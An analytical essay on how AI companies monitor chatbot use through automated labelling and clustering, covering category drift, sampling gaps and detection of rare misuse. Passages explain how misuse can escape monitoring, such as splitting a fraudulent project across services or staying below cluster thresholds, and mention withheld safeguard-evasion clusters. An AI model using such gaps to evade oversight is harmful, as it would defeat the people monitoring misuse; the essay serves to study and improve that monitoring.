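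Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through those platforms. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, and 62 came from neither. No team could have read all 133 million exchanges, so the review shows that a labelling model can be useful after the fact. But it found only what Sonnet 5 could detect, and it came too late to block anything. Clustering Claude.ai conversations would not have exposed the problem, because the contractors were working on other platforms.

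### What Anthropic withholds

Outsiders see only part of what monitoring finds. In the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, Anthropic gave the researchers most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, including those about people seeking guidance on prohibited activities. It altered or removed clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why.

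This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, so thousands could have been withheld. Withholding them is reasonable because describing a successful trick could teach it to others, but it also removes the evidence outsiders most need to judge how well the safeguards work. Anthropic could partly address this problem by publishing the number of such conversations and the kind of harm involved, without the method.

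Anthropic also publishes reports on individual cases of misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) covers the third report, from September 2026. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A single request like this would not form a cluster, so the company needs checks on individual conversations to catch it. Anthropic says that the cases in the report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable and novel. The cases show what some people attempt, while the election figures give a rough idea of how common one kind of violation is.

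### Automatic action

In 2024, Anthropic said it took no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone. The main reason was the risk to people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose software banned all 400 accounts in the cluster of letters to landlords. If 3% of the conversations did not belong there, the rate reviewers found in Clio's clusters, 12 people would lose their accounts by mistake. If the letters came from the charity's template, all 400 bans would be mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that automatic action would require more rigorous analysis and human oversight to make sure it was accurate and fair.

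Anthropic's classifiers can act automatically on single conversations by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping Claude from replying. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, flagged requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users are told.

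The difference in treatment is reasonable. A classifier assesses one request at a time, and a mistake means the user loses one reply. A ban based on a cluster would punish someone partly for what other people wrote, and they could lose their account.

Anthropic's 2025 description of its safeguards neither repeats nor withdraws the 2024 rule that a person must make the final decision. In it, the company says that it investigates patterns of violations before it warns users or closes accounts. Later practice is consistent with the rule. In the 2026 pilot, clusters that revealed violations went to the safety team for review, and self-assessment ranks conversations for people to read. The rule probably still holds, but users have no recent public commitment to rely on. The temptation to let a model make the decision will grow as the number of flagged conversations grows.

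## Comparing categories over time

Suppose requests for legal and housing help made up 12% of conversations with a company's model in January and 15% in June. The company might commission more training examples on tenancy, or its safety staff might look for a new kind of fraud. In both cases they would be assuming that people are asking for more legal and housing help, but the share can rise for other reasons.

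Users may have changed what they ask for, perhaps because a better model made legal questions worth asking. The sample may also have changed, perhaps because the June sample includes a new product. The company may have switched to another labelling model or reworded its prompt, or the category's boundary may have moved so that it now includes letters to insurers. Only a change in what users ask for is a change in use. A new labelling model or a moved boundary causes category drift, which is a change in what a category contains or how it is applied.

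A category's boundaries can shift without anyone deciding to change them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who graded language model outputs, and found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changes their criteria. For example, a reviewer might start by counting only letters to landlords, then read a letter to a letting agent and decide that it belongs too. The reviewer's later labels would then follow a different rule from the earlier ones.

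Such revisions are safest before a series begins. Anthropic (2026) did this for the new measures in its January report, *Economic primitives*. Staff compared the answers to several versions of each question with a human researcher's ratings, then reworded or dropped those that did badly. A simple question about whether Claude had succeeded at a task matched the human ratings better than a detailed one.

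A category's share also depends on how much people use the other categories. Counts and colleagues tracked M365 Copilot from June to September 2025, using about 310,000 conversations a week and the same labelling model throughout. The share of information requests fell by 5%, but they warn that other uses may have grown. If people make 30 million information requests in each of two months while their other requests grow from 70 million to 90 million, the share of information requests falls from 30% to 25%. Publishing the total volume alongside the shares would show whether information requests had fallen or other requests had grown.

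### A bridge sample

A bridge sample is a set of conversations labelled with both the old and the new method. It lets analysts distinguish a change in labelling from a change in the conversations. Suppose a company replaced its labelling model in April. If the new model puts 15% of June's conversations in a category and the old model puts 13% of the same conversations there, the two-point difference comes from the labelling.

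| Conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| January | 12% | not run |
| June | 13% | 15% |

The two June figures describe the same conversations, so the gap of two points between them comes from the labelling. The old model produced both the 12% and the 13%, so the remaining point comes from the conversations:

$$15-12=\underbrace{(15-13)}_{\text{labelling}}+\underbrace{(13-12)}_{\text{conversations}}$$

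This split can depend on the month. If the new model gave 13.5% on January's conversations, the labelling effect would be 1.5 points in January and 2 in June. That could happen if June had more of the borderline requests that the models label differently. Staff who still have January's conversations should therefore run both models on both months.

The remaining percentage point isn't necessarily a change in behaviour either. Suppose that in both months, legal help makes up 10% of conversations on the free plan and 20% on the paid plan. If the paid plan supplies 20% of the sample in January and 30% in June, the overall share rises from 12% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) to 13% (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20), although nothing has changed on either plan. Staff can check for this by recalculating June's share with January's mix of plans, which here gives 12% again. The check works only for differences the company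 records, and the company probably doesn't record which users are tenants.

The one-point rise is also subject to chance, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points at 10,000 conversations a month. The margin for the labelling effect is smaller because both models label the same conversations. It is about 0.4 points if the models disagree on 4% of them.

A bridge sample doesn't show which model is right, and for a trend this may not matter. If the labelling model's sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*) stay constant, a true change of Δ*θ* appears as

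$$\Delta p=(Se+Sp-1)\,\Delta\theta .$$

If a model assigns requests to a category with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a real rise of ten percentage points would appear as a rise of seven, which is still in the right direction. Switching to a more accurate model halfway through the series could distort the comparison more than using a mediocre one throughout.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

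Anthropic has run into most of these problems in its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for. The reports classify a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task, with or without giving feedback, and as augmented if the user learns something, revises work with Claude or has Claude check their work.

In September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, announced that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. They had also changed the labelling model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, so they ran the old model on the new data as well. The table adds the figures from the next report:

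| Conversations from | Labelling model | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Earlier Claude model | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | – |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 52% |

Appel and colleagues concluded that people really were delegating more, because the rise appeared with both models and across many occupations. They are probably right about the direction, but their claim that automation had overtaken augmentation depended on the model. About 4% of conversations were neither automation nor augmentation. If that share was similar with Sonnet 3.7, augmentation would have been about 51%, still ahead of automation.

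By November, augmentation was again more common than automation. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But it had also switched from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to classify the conversations. Anthropic described the effects of such switches as modest but gave no figure from the old model. Automation fell by four points, as much as the gap between the two models in August, so the August peak may be due as much to Sonnet 4 as to changes in how people used Claude.

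The change to Sonnet 4 may also have affected the figures on programming. Appel and colleagues found that creating code rose from 4.1% of use to 8.6% between March and August 2025, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggest this may be because models became more reliable. But 3.4 points of the 4.5-point rise came from one O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which isn't only about creating code.

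The debugging figures include two nearly identical O*NET tasks about modifying software to correct errors. One rose from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other fell from 4.8% to 2.7%. A change in users' behaviour is unlikely to have caused this, but a new labelling model could easily assign the same requests to the other task. Together the two tasks fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, a smaller change than either shows alone. Analysts should merge near-duplicates like these before they look for trends.

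Category shares can change with the timing of the sample and the mix of users. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter holidays in some countries and adds that a surge in sign-ups brought more casual users.

Part of the rise in personal use follows from the fall in coursework. Excluding coursework, personal use made up 35 of the remaining 81 points in November, or 43%. If that proportion had held in February, personal use would have been 43% of 88 points, or 38%. So the fall in coursework accounts for about three of the seven points, and the other four need another explanation, such as the new users.

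The unit of counting can change too. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller calls to the model, and the Index labels each call as a separate task. A programmer who moves from the chat window to Claude Code removes one conversation from the Claude.ai figures and may add several records to the figures for developers' traffic. Denominators can also differ within a report. The January report gives computer and mathematical tasks as 46% of developers' traffic in one chapter and 52% in another, though both use the November sample. The share for office work is also higher in the chapter that gives 52%, so that chapter probably leaves some records out.

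Until June 2026, each report relied on about a week of data. Anthropic (2026) then began sampling continuously and found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. The November and February samples both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday, so weekends can't explain the difference between them. But a one-week sample can easily coincide with a deadline or a holiday. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

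Continuous sampling solves this problem but creates a new break in the series, because the June report also combines chat with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. To link the old and new series, Anthropic could sample one week of chat conversations from the new data using the old method and publish both results.

### New users and old habits

Even an accurately measured change in overall use doesn't mean that any individual user's behaviour has changed. Hicke and Tomlinson studied Bing Copilot from April to September 2024, using one labelling model and one set of categories throughout. To measure overall use, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

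To find out whether individuals had changed in the same way, the study followed 11,905 people from their first recorded conversation and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Sentence length, a rough measure of complexity, rose by only 6% to 10%. Changes in overall use were about three times as large as those in individuals. Most of the overall trend came from new arrivals, who behaved differently from the start.

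Hicke and Tomlinson had no record of when people joined, so they left out everyone who had used Copilot between January and March. They applied this filter to the daily samples too. Their trends describe people who arrived, or came back, after March, so they may not hold for Copilot's established users. They may not hold for other chatbots either. Complex research fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of conversations in WildChat, but its share rose in Copilot.

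Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found more change within individuals. They used one model to label ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026, and found that expressive conversations became more common among individual users as well as overall. People had more time to change over three years than over six months. But everyone in the study was still using ChatGPT when recruited, so people who had stopped using it are missing from the data for earlier years. The increase may be typical only of people who kept using ChatGPT.

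Comparing old and new users on a single date is weaker evidence than following the same accounts over time. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four with further controls. Anthropic thinks people may learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with and unsuccessful users may have left. Hicke and Tomlinson's results favour these alternatives, since Copilot's most active users already stood out in their early conversations.

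A company deciding how many tenancy questions to put in its next test only needs to know how common they are, regardless of who asks them. But showing that people increasingly rely on chatbots for legal advice requires evidence about the same people at different times.

### Measuring agreement between two sets of clusters

If the categories come from clustering, a new run can produce different ones even from the same conversations. Suppose there are four requests: a letter about a deposit, a question about a deposit, a letter about repairs and a question about repairs. With two clusters, k-means might group them by subject (deposits and repairs) or by form (letters and questions). If their embeddings lie at the corners of a square, both groupings have the same total squared distance, and the result depends on the starting centroids. In a real system, the labelling model may also word its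 summaries differently each time, and changing the number of clusters can move every boundary.

The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings of the same items agree. Let *N* be the number of possible pairs of conversations. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, *B* the number that the second puts together, and *S* the number that both put together. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{N},$$

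where *E* is the value of *S* to expect if the clusters kept their sizes but their members were random. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The four requests form six pairs. Each grouping keeps two of those pairs together, but no pair is together in both, so *E* is 2 × 2 / 6, or 0.67, and the index is (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67), or −0.5. The groupings agree less than they would by chance, although both are sensible.

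In a milder disagreement over conversations numbered 1 to 6, one run produces the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another produces {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Here *N* is 15, *A* is 6, *B* is 7 and *S* is 4, so *E* is 2.8 and the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Moving one conversation has a large effect because there are only six.

The index compares two groupings of the same items, so an analyst can't use it to compare January's clusters of January's conversations with June's clusters of June's. The analyst can instead group June's conversations twice, once by assigning them to January's clusters and once by clustering them afresh, and compare the results. The score doesn't depend on the clusters' names, so it won't show whether a new name is misleading. Because the index counts pairs of conversations, it also gives large clusters much more weight. A cluster of 1,000 conversations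 contains 499,500 pairs and one of 50 contains 1,225, so a small fraud cluster could be scattered among other clusters with almost no effect on the score.

Oliya and colleagues compared the topics that RAILS found in Zendesk's support tickets with a reference set that another language model produced by a different procedure. The index was 0.44 for a food delivery company and between 0.14 and 0.20 for the other three clients. HDBSCAN scored between 0.06 and 0.29. Changing the order of the tickets hardly affected RAILS's scores, but two runs can be equally close to a reference set and still differ from each other. The low scores show that two reasonable methods can divide the same tickets very differently, so a topic's size in one run is a poor baseline for another. They don't prove that any of the topics were bad.

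### Keeping a series comparable

A short fixed list, such as OpenAI's 24 topics, avoids having to match clusters over time, but it can hide changes within a topic. For example, questions about religious practice could replace questions about symptoms within "practical guidance" without changing the published figure.

Versioned categories allow more detail. Each version should record the definitions, the prompt, the labelling model, the sampling rules and a mapping to the previous version. If version 2 splits "legal help" into "tenancy" and "other legal help", analysts can add the two together to continue the old series. But if January's requests were labelled under version 1, the totals don't show what share of legal help was tenancy. Applying June's share, say 30%, to January assumes that the share hasn't changed, which may be what analysts want to find out. Keeping old releases helps them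 compare versions. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the public dataset behind the reports, has a separate folder for the March 2025 release with its own documentation and cluster data, but someone still has to match the categories across releases.

A company can instead add new conversations to existing clusters, as Zendesk does each week by starting RAILS with the previous week's labels. The clusters then keep their names, but the kinds of requests in them may gradually change. K-means puts even a new kind of request in the nearest existing cluster unless staff set a maximum distance. Oliya and colleagues add that changing the embedding model means processing and clustering the whole history again.

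Relabelling old conversations with the new model gives the cleanest comparison, because one method then covers the whole period. It is also cheap. The corrected estimate for Clio at 2024 prices is less than $100 per 100,000 conversations, so relabelling twelve monthly samples of that size would cost less than $1,200. But a company that has to delete conversations after 30 days can't relabel January's in June. Stored summaries are only a partial substitute. If nobody asked in January whether users were angry, a summary that says "write a letter to a landlord" can't show it.

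Keeping every conversation for longer would solve this but reduce users' privacy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided the problem because the users had kept their own histories and chose to donate them. A company could also keep a small permanent test set of conversations that users have agreed to share, and run each new labelling model on it. This would show whether a new model labels differently, but the company couldn't reliably use the results to correct figures for current use, because people who share conversations aren't typical and the set will become dated.

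Whichever of these remedies a company chooses, it should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one sampling period whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a definition. It has to do this before it deletes the conversations or loses access to the old model.

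## What the categories miss

Even if a company keeps its categories comparable from month to month, its figures describe only the conversations in its sample. If no category for fraudulent letters to landlords appears, it may be that nobody is writing them, or the letters may be too rare to form a cluster, come through a product the study leaves out, or be in a cluster with a harmless name.

### Rare requests

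Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a fraudulent letter. A sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size of each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot, would contain about 25 of them. If the aggregation threshold is 50 conversations, the software will discard a cluster of 25 to protect privacy. (Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum, so 50 is only an example.)

The number of letters, *X*, varies from one random sample to the next. It roughly follows a Poisson distribution whose mean, *λ*, is the sample size multiplied by the rate, so the chance of getting at least 50 is

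$$\Pr[X\ge 50]=1-\sum_{x=0}^{49}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}.$$

When *λ* is 25, this chance is about 7 in a million. Doubling the sample to 500,000 raises it to 52%. A 95% chance requires a *λ* of about 62.2, or roughly 622,000 conversations. If a sample of 250,000 produces no such cluster, an analyst can rule out only rates above about one in 4,000. At ten million conversations a day, there could still be as many as 2,500 fraudulent letters a day.

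These figures hold only if the clustering puts all the letters in one cluster. If half end up in clusters about debt collection, the required sample doubles to more than 1.2 million. The threshold also applies to accounts, so 60 letters from a handful of accounts could still fail it.

With k-means, the 25 fraudulent letters may not form their own cluster. They could be grouped with 100 honest letters in a cluster of 125, which would pass the threshold. The naming model would receive 50 of the 125 summaries, about ten of them of fraudulent letters. It is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of its input, so it would probably produce something like "draft letters in disputes with landlords". In the pilot, Anthropic also merged some clusters that were too small to release, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities.

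Published figures for rare requests are therefore too low, and often zero. A larger sample helps only if the clusters are also small enough to separate rare requests from common ones.

### Conversations outside the sample

Most published studies leave out large groups of users. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* lists the exclusions in OpenAI's 2025 study, which are the longest in this table:

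| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude.ai, free and Pro plans | Business plans, developers' traffic, customers whose data Anthropic may not retain |
| Chatterji and colleagues (OpenAI) | ChatGPT consumer plans | Business, education and developers' traffic; logged-out users; under-18s; people who opted out of training; deleted or banned accounts |
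| Appel and colleagues (Anthropic) | Claude.ai, free and Pro plans, and about half of developers' traffic | Business chat plans and the other half of developers' traffic |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Claude.ai and Claude Code, individual plans | Business plans, developers' traffic, Claude Code users who had not agreed to training on their data |
| Counts and colleagues (Microsoft) | M365 Copilot | Schools, universities, data under the EU Data Boundary |

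Leaving out banned accounts makes a study undercount misuse, which matters a great deal for safety. Suppose users generate 1,000 fraudulent letters, and the company bans the accounts behind 800 of them before it draws the sample. Only 200 letters remain, so the study would find about a fifth of the fraud. The better the company is at catching offenders, the less misuse such a study will find. That is acceptable in a study of ordinary use, but the results are a poor measure of how often people break the rules.

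The study excluded minors, so it is likely to have missed a lot of schoolwork. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and teenagers are probably heavy users too.

The gap is larger for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Developers often run them through a programming interface, and most of these studies leave out that kind of use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people typically make most of the planning decisions while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry them out. But a person was giving instructions in these sessions, so they can't show what agents do when they run unattended. Unattended use may include misuse, since someone who wanted 400 fraudulent letters would have good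 reason to automate the job.

Two newer studies cover more of this traffic. *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 million interactions from the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the Gemini programming interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers who use OpenRouter may differ from those who buy directly from one company, so its figures may not represent the traffic that a study of Claude or ChatGPT leaves out.

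Missing traffic can make a figure too high or too low. Leaving out developers understates automated work and overstates personal use, and leaving out banned accounts understates misuse.

### Several requests in one conversation

Clio puts each conversation in one cluster, but about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. In a sample of 250,000, at least 25,000 topics go uncounted. The loss is greatest for subjects that people usually raise in passing. If deposit disputes are the main topic in 1% of conversations and a side topic in another 1%, the clusters will show about half of the conversations that mention them. Harmful side topics are less likely to be missed, because Clio's summaries of long conversations tend to keep the more harmful requests.

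Allowing several labels reduces the problem. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) did this for three public collections, using a taxonomy of functions that users want the model to perform, such as retrieving information or generating content. The shares of conversations with each of seven functions add up to 207% in WildChat and 298% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. The average conversation therefore had at least two functions in WildChat and about three in ShareGPT. These totals don't show how many separate requests people made, because one request can have two functions, like the tenant's request for legal information and a letter.

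*ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that users' intentions change during longer conversations. A summary that has to name one overall request will miss these changes. Testing categories on WildChat will not reveal much of this problem because more than 60% of its conversations have only two turns, according to the same paper. The median in the paper's own dataset is eight turns.

### One project in several conversations

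The opposite problem occurs when someone divides a harmful project into harmless parts. A fraudster could ask one company's chatbot for a letting agency's letterhead and another's for a demand for payment, and neither company would have both requests. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system could miss misuse spread across different models. Reviewing all of an account's conversations together helps when the person uses one account. To find a project that spans companies, the companies would have to share information about suspicious users, which raises privacy problems of its own.

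Outside researchers have even less information. In WildChat, they can link conversations only through a scrambled version of the user's internet address. Because many people can share an address, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed every address with more than 161 conversations, along with those linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. The filter suits studies of ordinary users, but it would also remove a fraudster who sent 400 letters from one address. Linking by address would also make a fraudster who kept changing networks look like many different people.

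Split projects make coordinated misuse look rarer than it is, and each part may add to the count of some harmless category.

### Intent

An honest tenant and a fraudster can send exactly the same request. If 2 in every 100 people who send it are fraudsters, no model, however capable, can identify those two from the request alone. It can label all 100 honest and miss the fraud, or label all 100 suspicious and be wrong about 98 of them.

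Clio's labelling model is instructed to assume neither good nor bad faith, so its summaries should describe the request as the user presents it. Tamkin and colleagues say that the stated request may differ from what the user wants, and that the model can also misread slang, sarcasm or references to recent news. Fraud looks rarer when a fraudster claims to be a tenant, and it may look more common when a novelist asks how a character would forge a signature.

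More context, such as the account's age or other conversations, can separate some of these cases. Researchers can also ask people directly, as in *ThoughtTrace*, where participants described their tasks and what they expected from the AI. Asking is useful for learning what students or patients want, but few fraudsters would answer honestly.

A transcript doesn't show what happened afterwards either. The tenant may never have sent her letter, and a fraudulent demand may never have reached anyone. A category measures what people asked for, which is only indirect evidence of harm.

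### What broad topics contained in four countries

A category can be the right size and still hide what matters about the requests in it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's clusters of ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan show how much conversations can vary within a broad scheme.

Health and wellness was the largest cluster in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil but were not among the 15 largest clusters in any other country. Online earning made up 5.7% in India and 5.9% in Pakistan. When the researchers combined clusters into themes, finance and earning made up 17.7% of conversations in India but 3.3% in Nigeria. A company that planned its tests from the worldwide average would have little reason to include doubtful schemes for making money on YouTube.

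The online earning figures probably overstate national use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their participants on Clickworker, a site where people do small paid tasks, which means many of them were already earning money online. Their sample also leaves out people who reach AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. The differences between countries may partly reflect who signed up in each.

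One of the researchers also read 100 conversations from each country, all of which the labelling model had classified as "expressing". Nearly all contained a request as well. In one, a user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that tests that treat emotional support and practical tasks separately will miss the typical case.

The examples support testing the two together, but they are weak evidence about how rare purely emotional conversations are. The model selected the 400 conversations, and in the validation test a human agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. Many of the 400 were therefore probably ordinary requests with some personal detail, which would explain why they contained requests.

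Privacy rules can also remove detail. Tamkin and colleagues say that their protections may hide clusters about public figures or organisations. During an election, an analyst might see "write posts about a candidate" but not which candidate, even if nearly all the posts attacked the same person.

### Languages

Clio's accuracy on artificial conversations varied by less than three percentage points across the 15 languages Tamkin and colleagues tested. It was 94.1% for Hindi and 93.9% for Arabic. With about 1,300 conversations per language, each figure has a margin of error of just over one percentage point, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

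This is good evidence that the system can identify a broad topic in standard written text in these languages. But a Claude model wrote the test conversations, and real messages are often messier. People in India and Pakistan, for example, may write Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters or mix it with English. The test didn't include Urdu or any major Nigerian language. Tamkin and colleagues published results by language only for the harmless conversations. Accuracy on the concerning ones was 84% overall but could be much lower in some languages.

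Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's language-detection software often misidentified Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, so they recorded only whether a conversation was in the country's dominant language. The conversations their clustering left out were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code, so people who mix languages were more likely to be missing from the clusters.

In India, 88.6% of conversations in which users delegated a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Most of this gap came from differences in topic, since it nearly disappeared within the same cluster. Even so, a labelling model that works less well outside English will make more mistakes on expressive conversations than on delegated tasks.

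Good accuracy in a language also doesn't guarantee categories for its speakers' concerns. Tamkin and colleagues looked for such concerns by comparing how common each cluster was in different languages, and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care. Analysts could do the same for smaller languages, but many of the clusters would be too small to pass the threshold.

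### Why a missing category proves little

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports on chatbot use don't mention erotic content, although journalists and researchers have documented it widely. It suggests that the companies may have included these conversations in a broader category, such as content creation. Clustering can find such conversations. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it named one large cluster "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

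Outside researchers sometimes remove explicit, adversarial or toxic conversations before analysis. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with the 478,498 English conversations among WildChat's million or so, excludes those marked as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, and samples 100,000 of the rest. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses 37,845 conversations from a version of WildChat that omits those flagged as toxic. Both choices are reasonable for studying everyday use, but a taxonomy built from either set would have no category for most of the material that worries a safety team.

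The lack of a category for some behaviour is evidence that the behaviour is absent only if it would have produced a category had it occurred. A company can test this by having staff write 200 varied conversations about fraudulent letters, add 25, 50, 100 and then all 200 to copies of a real sample, and record how many it takes for a recognisable cluster to appear. The number would probably be higher for real conversations, because artificial ones tend to resemble one another more. The company would have reason to keep the exact number private, as Anthropic does with its number of clusters.

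### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before clustering | Rare requests within a known subject | Subjects nobody thought to filter for |
| Targeted questions | Side topics and details that the main summary omits | Anything nobody asked about |
| Classifiers on every conversation | Single cases of known kinds of misuse | New kinds of misuse and well-disguised intent |
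| Reading outliers | Unusual requests that nobody listed | Harmful requests that look ordinary |
| User surveys | Use of other products, and what people did afterwards | Uses that people forget or hide |
| Donated chats | Full text, sometimes from several companies | What people choose not to share |
| Outside researchers' questions | Subjects the company had not considered | Traffic the company leaves out |

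A classifier run on every conversation should be the first choice for detecting a known and very dangerous kind of request, because it can flag a single case. Anthropic also recommends using classifiers to measure how common something is and clusters to show what each category contains. But a classifier for rare misuse produces many false alarms, so staff still have to check what it flags.

Filtering works even when the filter makes mistakes. Suppose ten million conversations contain 1,000 fraudulent letters, and a filter keeps 90% of the letters and 0.1% of everything else. About 10,900 conversations remain, of which 900 are fraudulent letters. This raises their share from 0.01% to about 8%, enough to form several clusters. Tamkin and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku as a filter for their election monitoring. Reading all ten million conversations would cost about $2,500 at the model's 2024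 price, using their assumption of 1,000 tokens per conversation, plus the cost of the instructions.

Targeted questions are useful for finding problems that the main summary doesn't show. For example, if the company wants to know about cheating, it can ask whether each conversation shows signs of a graded test and allow "no sign" as an answer.

None of these three methods finds a danger that nobody has imagined. To look for such dangers, authorised staff could read the conversations that fit their clusters worst. In a sample of 250,000, reading the 250 conversations whose summaries are furthest from their centroids would take about four hours, at a minute per conversation. Most would probably be unusual but harmless. The method would also miss the fraudulent letters, because they closely resemble honest ones.

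Surveys reach people whose conversations never enter a company's sample, but the results depend on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be true because large firms employ more people and employees can use a chatbot their employer never adopted.

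Donated chats let outsiders read what people wrote, including on companion apps that otherwise release little data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Removing very short chats and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity left 145. People had chosen which chats to share, so the most embarrassing or incriminating ones may be missing. Asking for a complete history, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, removes that choice, but some people will then refuse to take part.

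Combining collections of conversations helps more with studying common uses than rare ones. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, covering 5,000 users and 52 models. Outsiders can use it to check company reports on common uses, but a request that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear in it only two or three times.

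The 2026 pilot gave outside researchers access to much larger samples. Anthropic says the groups pursued research its own staff would not have thought to design, but that the pilot was slow and took a lot of resources. The groups could choose their questions, but they had no access to data from business plans or developers' traffic. An outside group that wanted to study unattended agents would first need Anthropic to include those agents in the sample.

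## Models defining the categories that shape models

At Anthropic, Claude sorts users' requests into categories, which influence how the company trains and tests its next model. The next model then does the sorting. This process is circular, because models help define, label and test the categories used to shape models. If Claude regularly misses some kind of request, the next model may get too little training on it, and a test built from the same categories may not reveal the weakness.

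### Which steps are on record

Anthropic has described every step, but in different projects:

| Step | What Anthropic has described |
|---|---|
| Summarising requests and naming clusters | Claude does both |
| Scoring conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave concern scores in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded conversations for sycophancy in 2026 |
| Choosing what to train on | Staff chose relationship advice on the basis of the sycophancy grades |
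| Producing training data | Claude wrote replies to synthetic scenarios, and another instance graded them |
| Writing tests | A language model wrote tasks from clusters for Claude Mythos Preview's preference test |
| Grading tests | Automated graders scored the new models' replies in the sycophancy retest |
| Handing over the sorting | Anthropic has repeatedly switched to newer Claude models for labelling, as Tamkin and colleagues planned for Clio |

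That a labelling error survives all these steps and reaches the next model is an inference. No company has published a case of it.

The work on relationship advice comes closest to a complete loop, but people still intervened. Anthropic took its nine domains of personal guidance from earlier research instead of having Claude invent them, and these domains covered 98% of the conversations. Staff also checked a small subset of Claude's grades by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

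### An error followed round the loop

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's housing requests come from tenants whose landlord is evicting them illegally. Most of them write that the landlord has changed the locks, or ask for help finding a room by Friday, without calling it an illegal eviction. The labelling model recognises one in five of these requests and files the rest under headings such as "moving house". Illegal eviction then appears to make up 1% of housing requests.

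Staff commission 10,000 training examples on housing and divide them in proportion to the categories. If *N* is the number of examples, *θ* the true share of the problem and *s* the fraction of cases that the labelling model recognises, the problem gets

$$n=N\,\theta\,s$$

examples. Here that is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 100 instead of 500.

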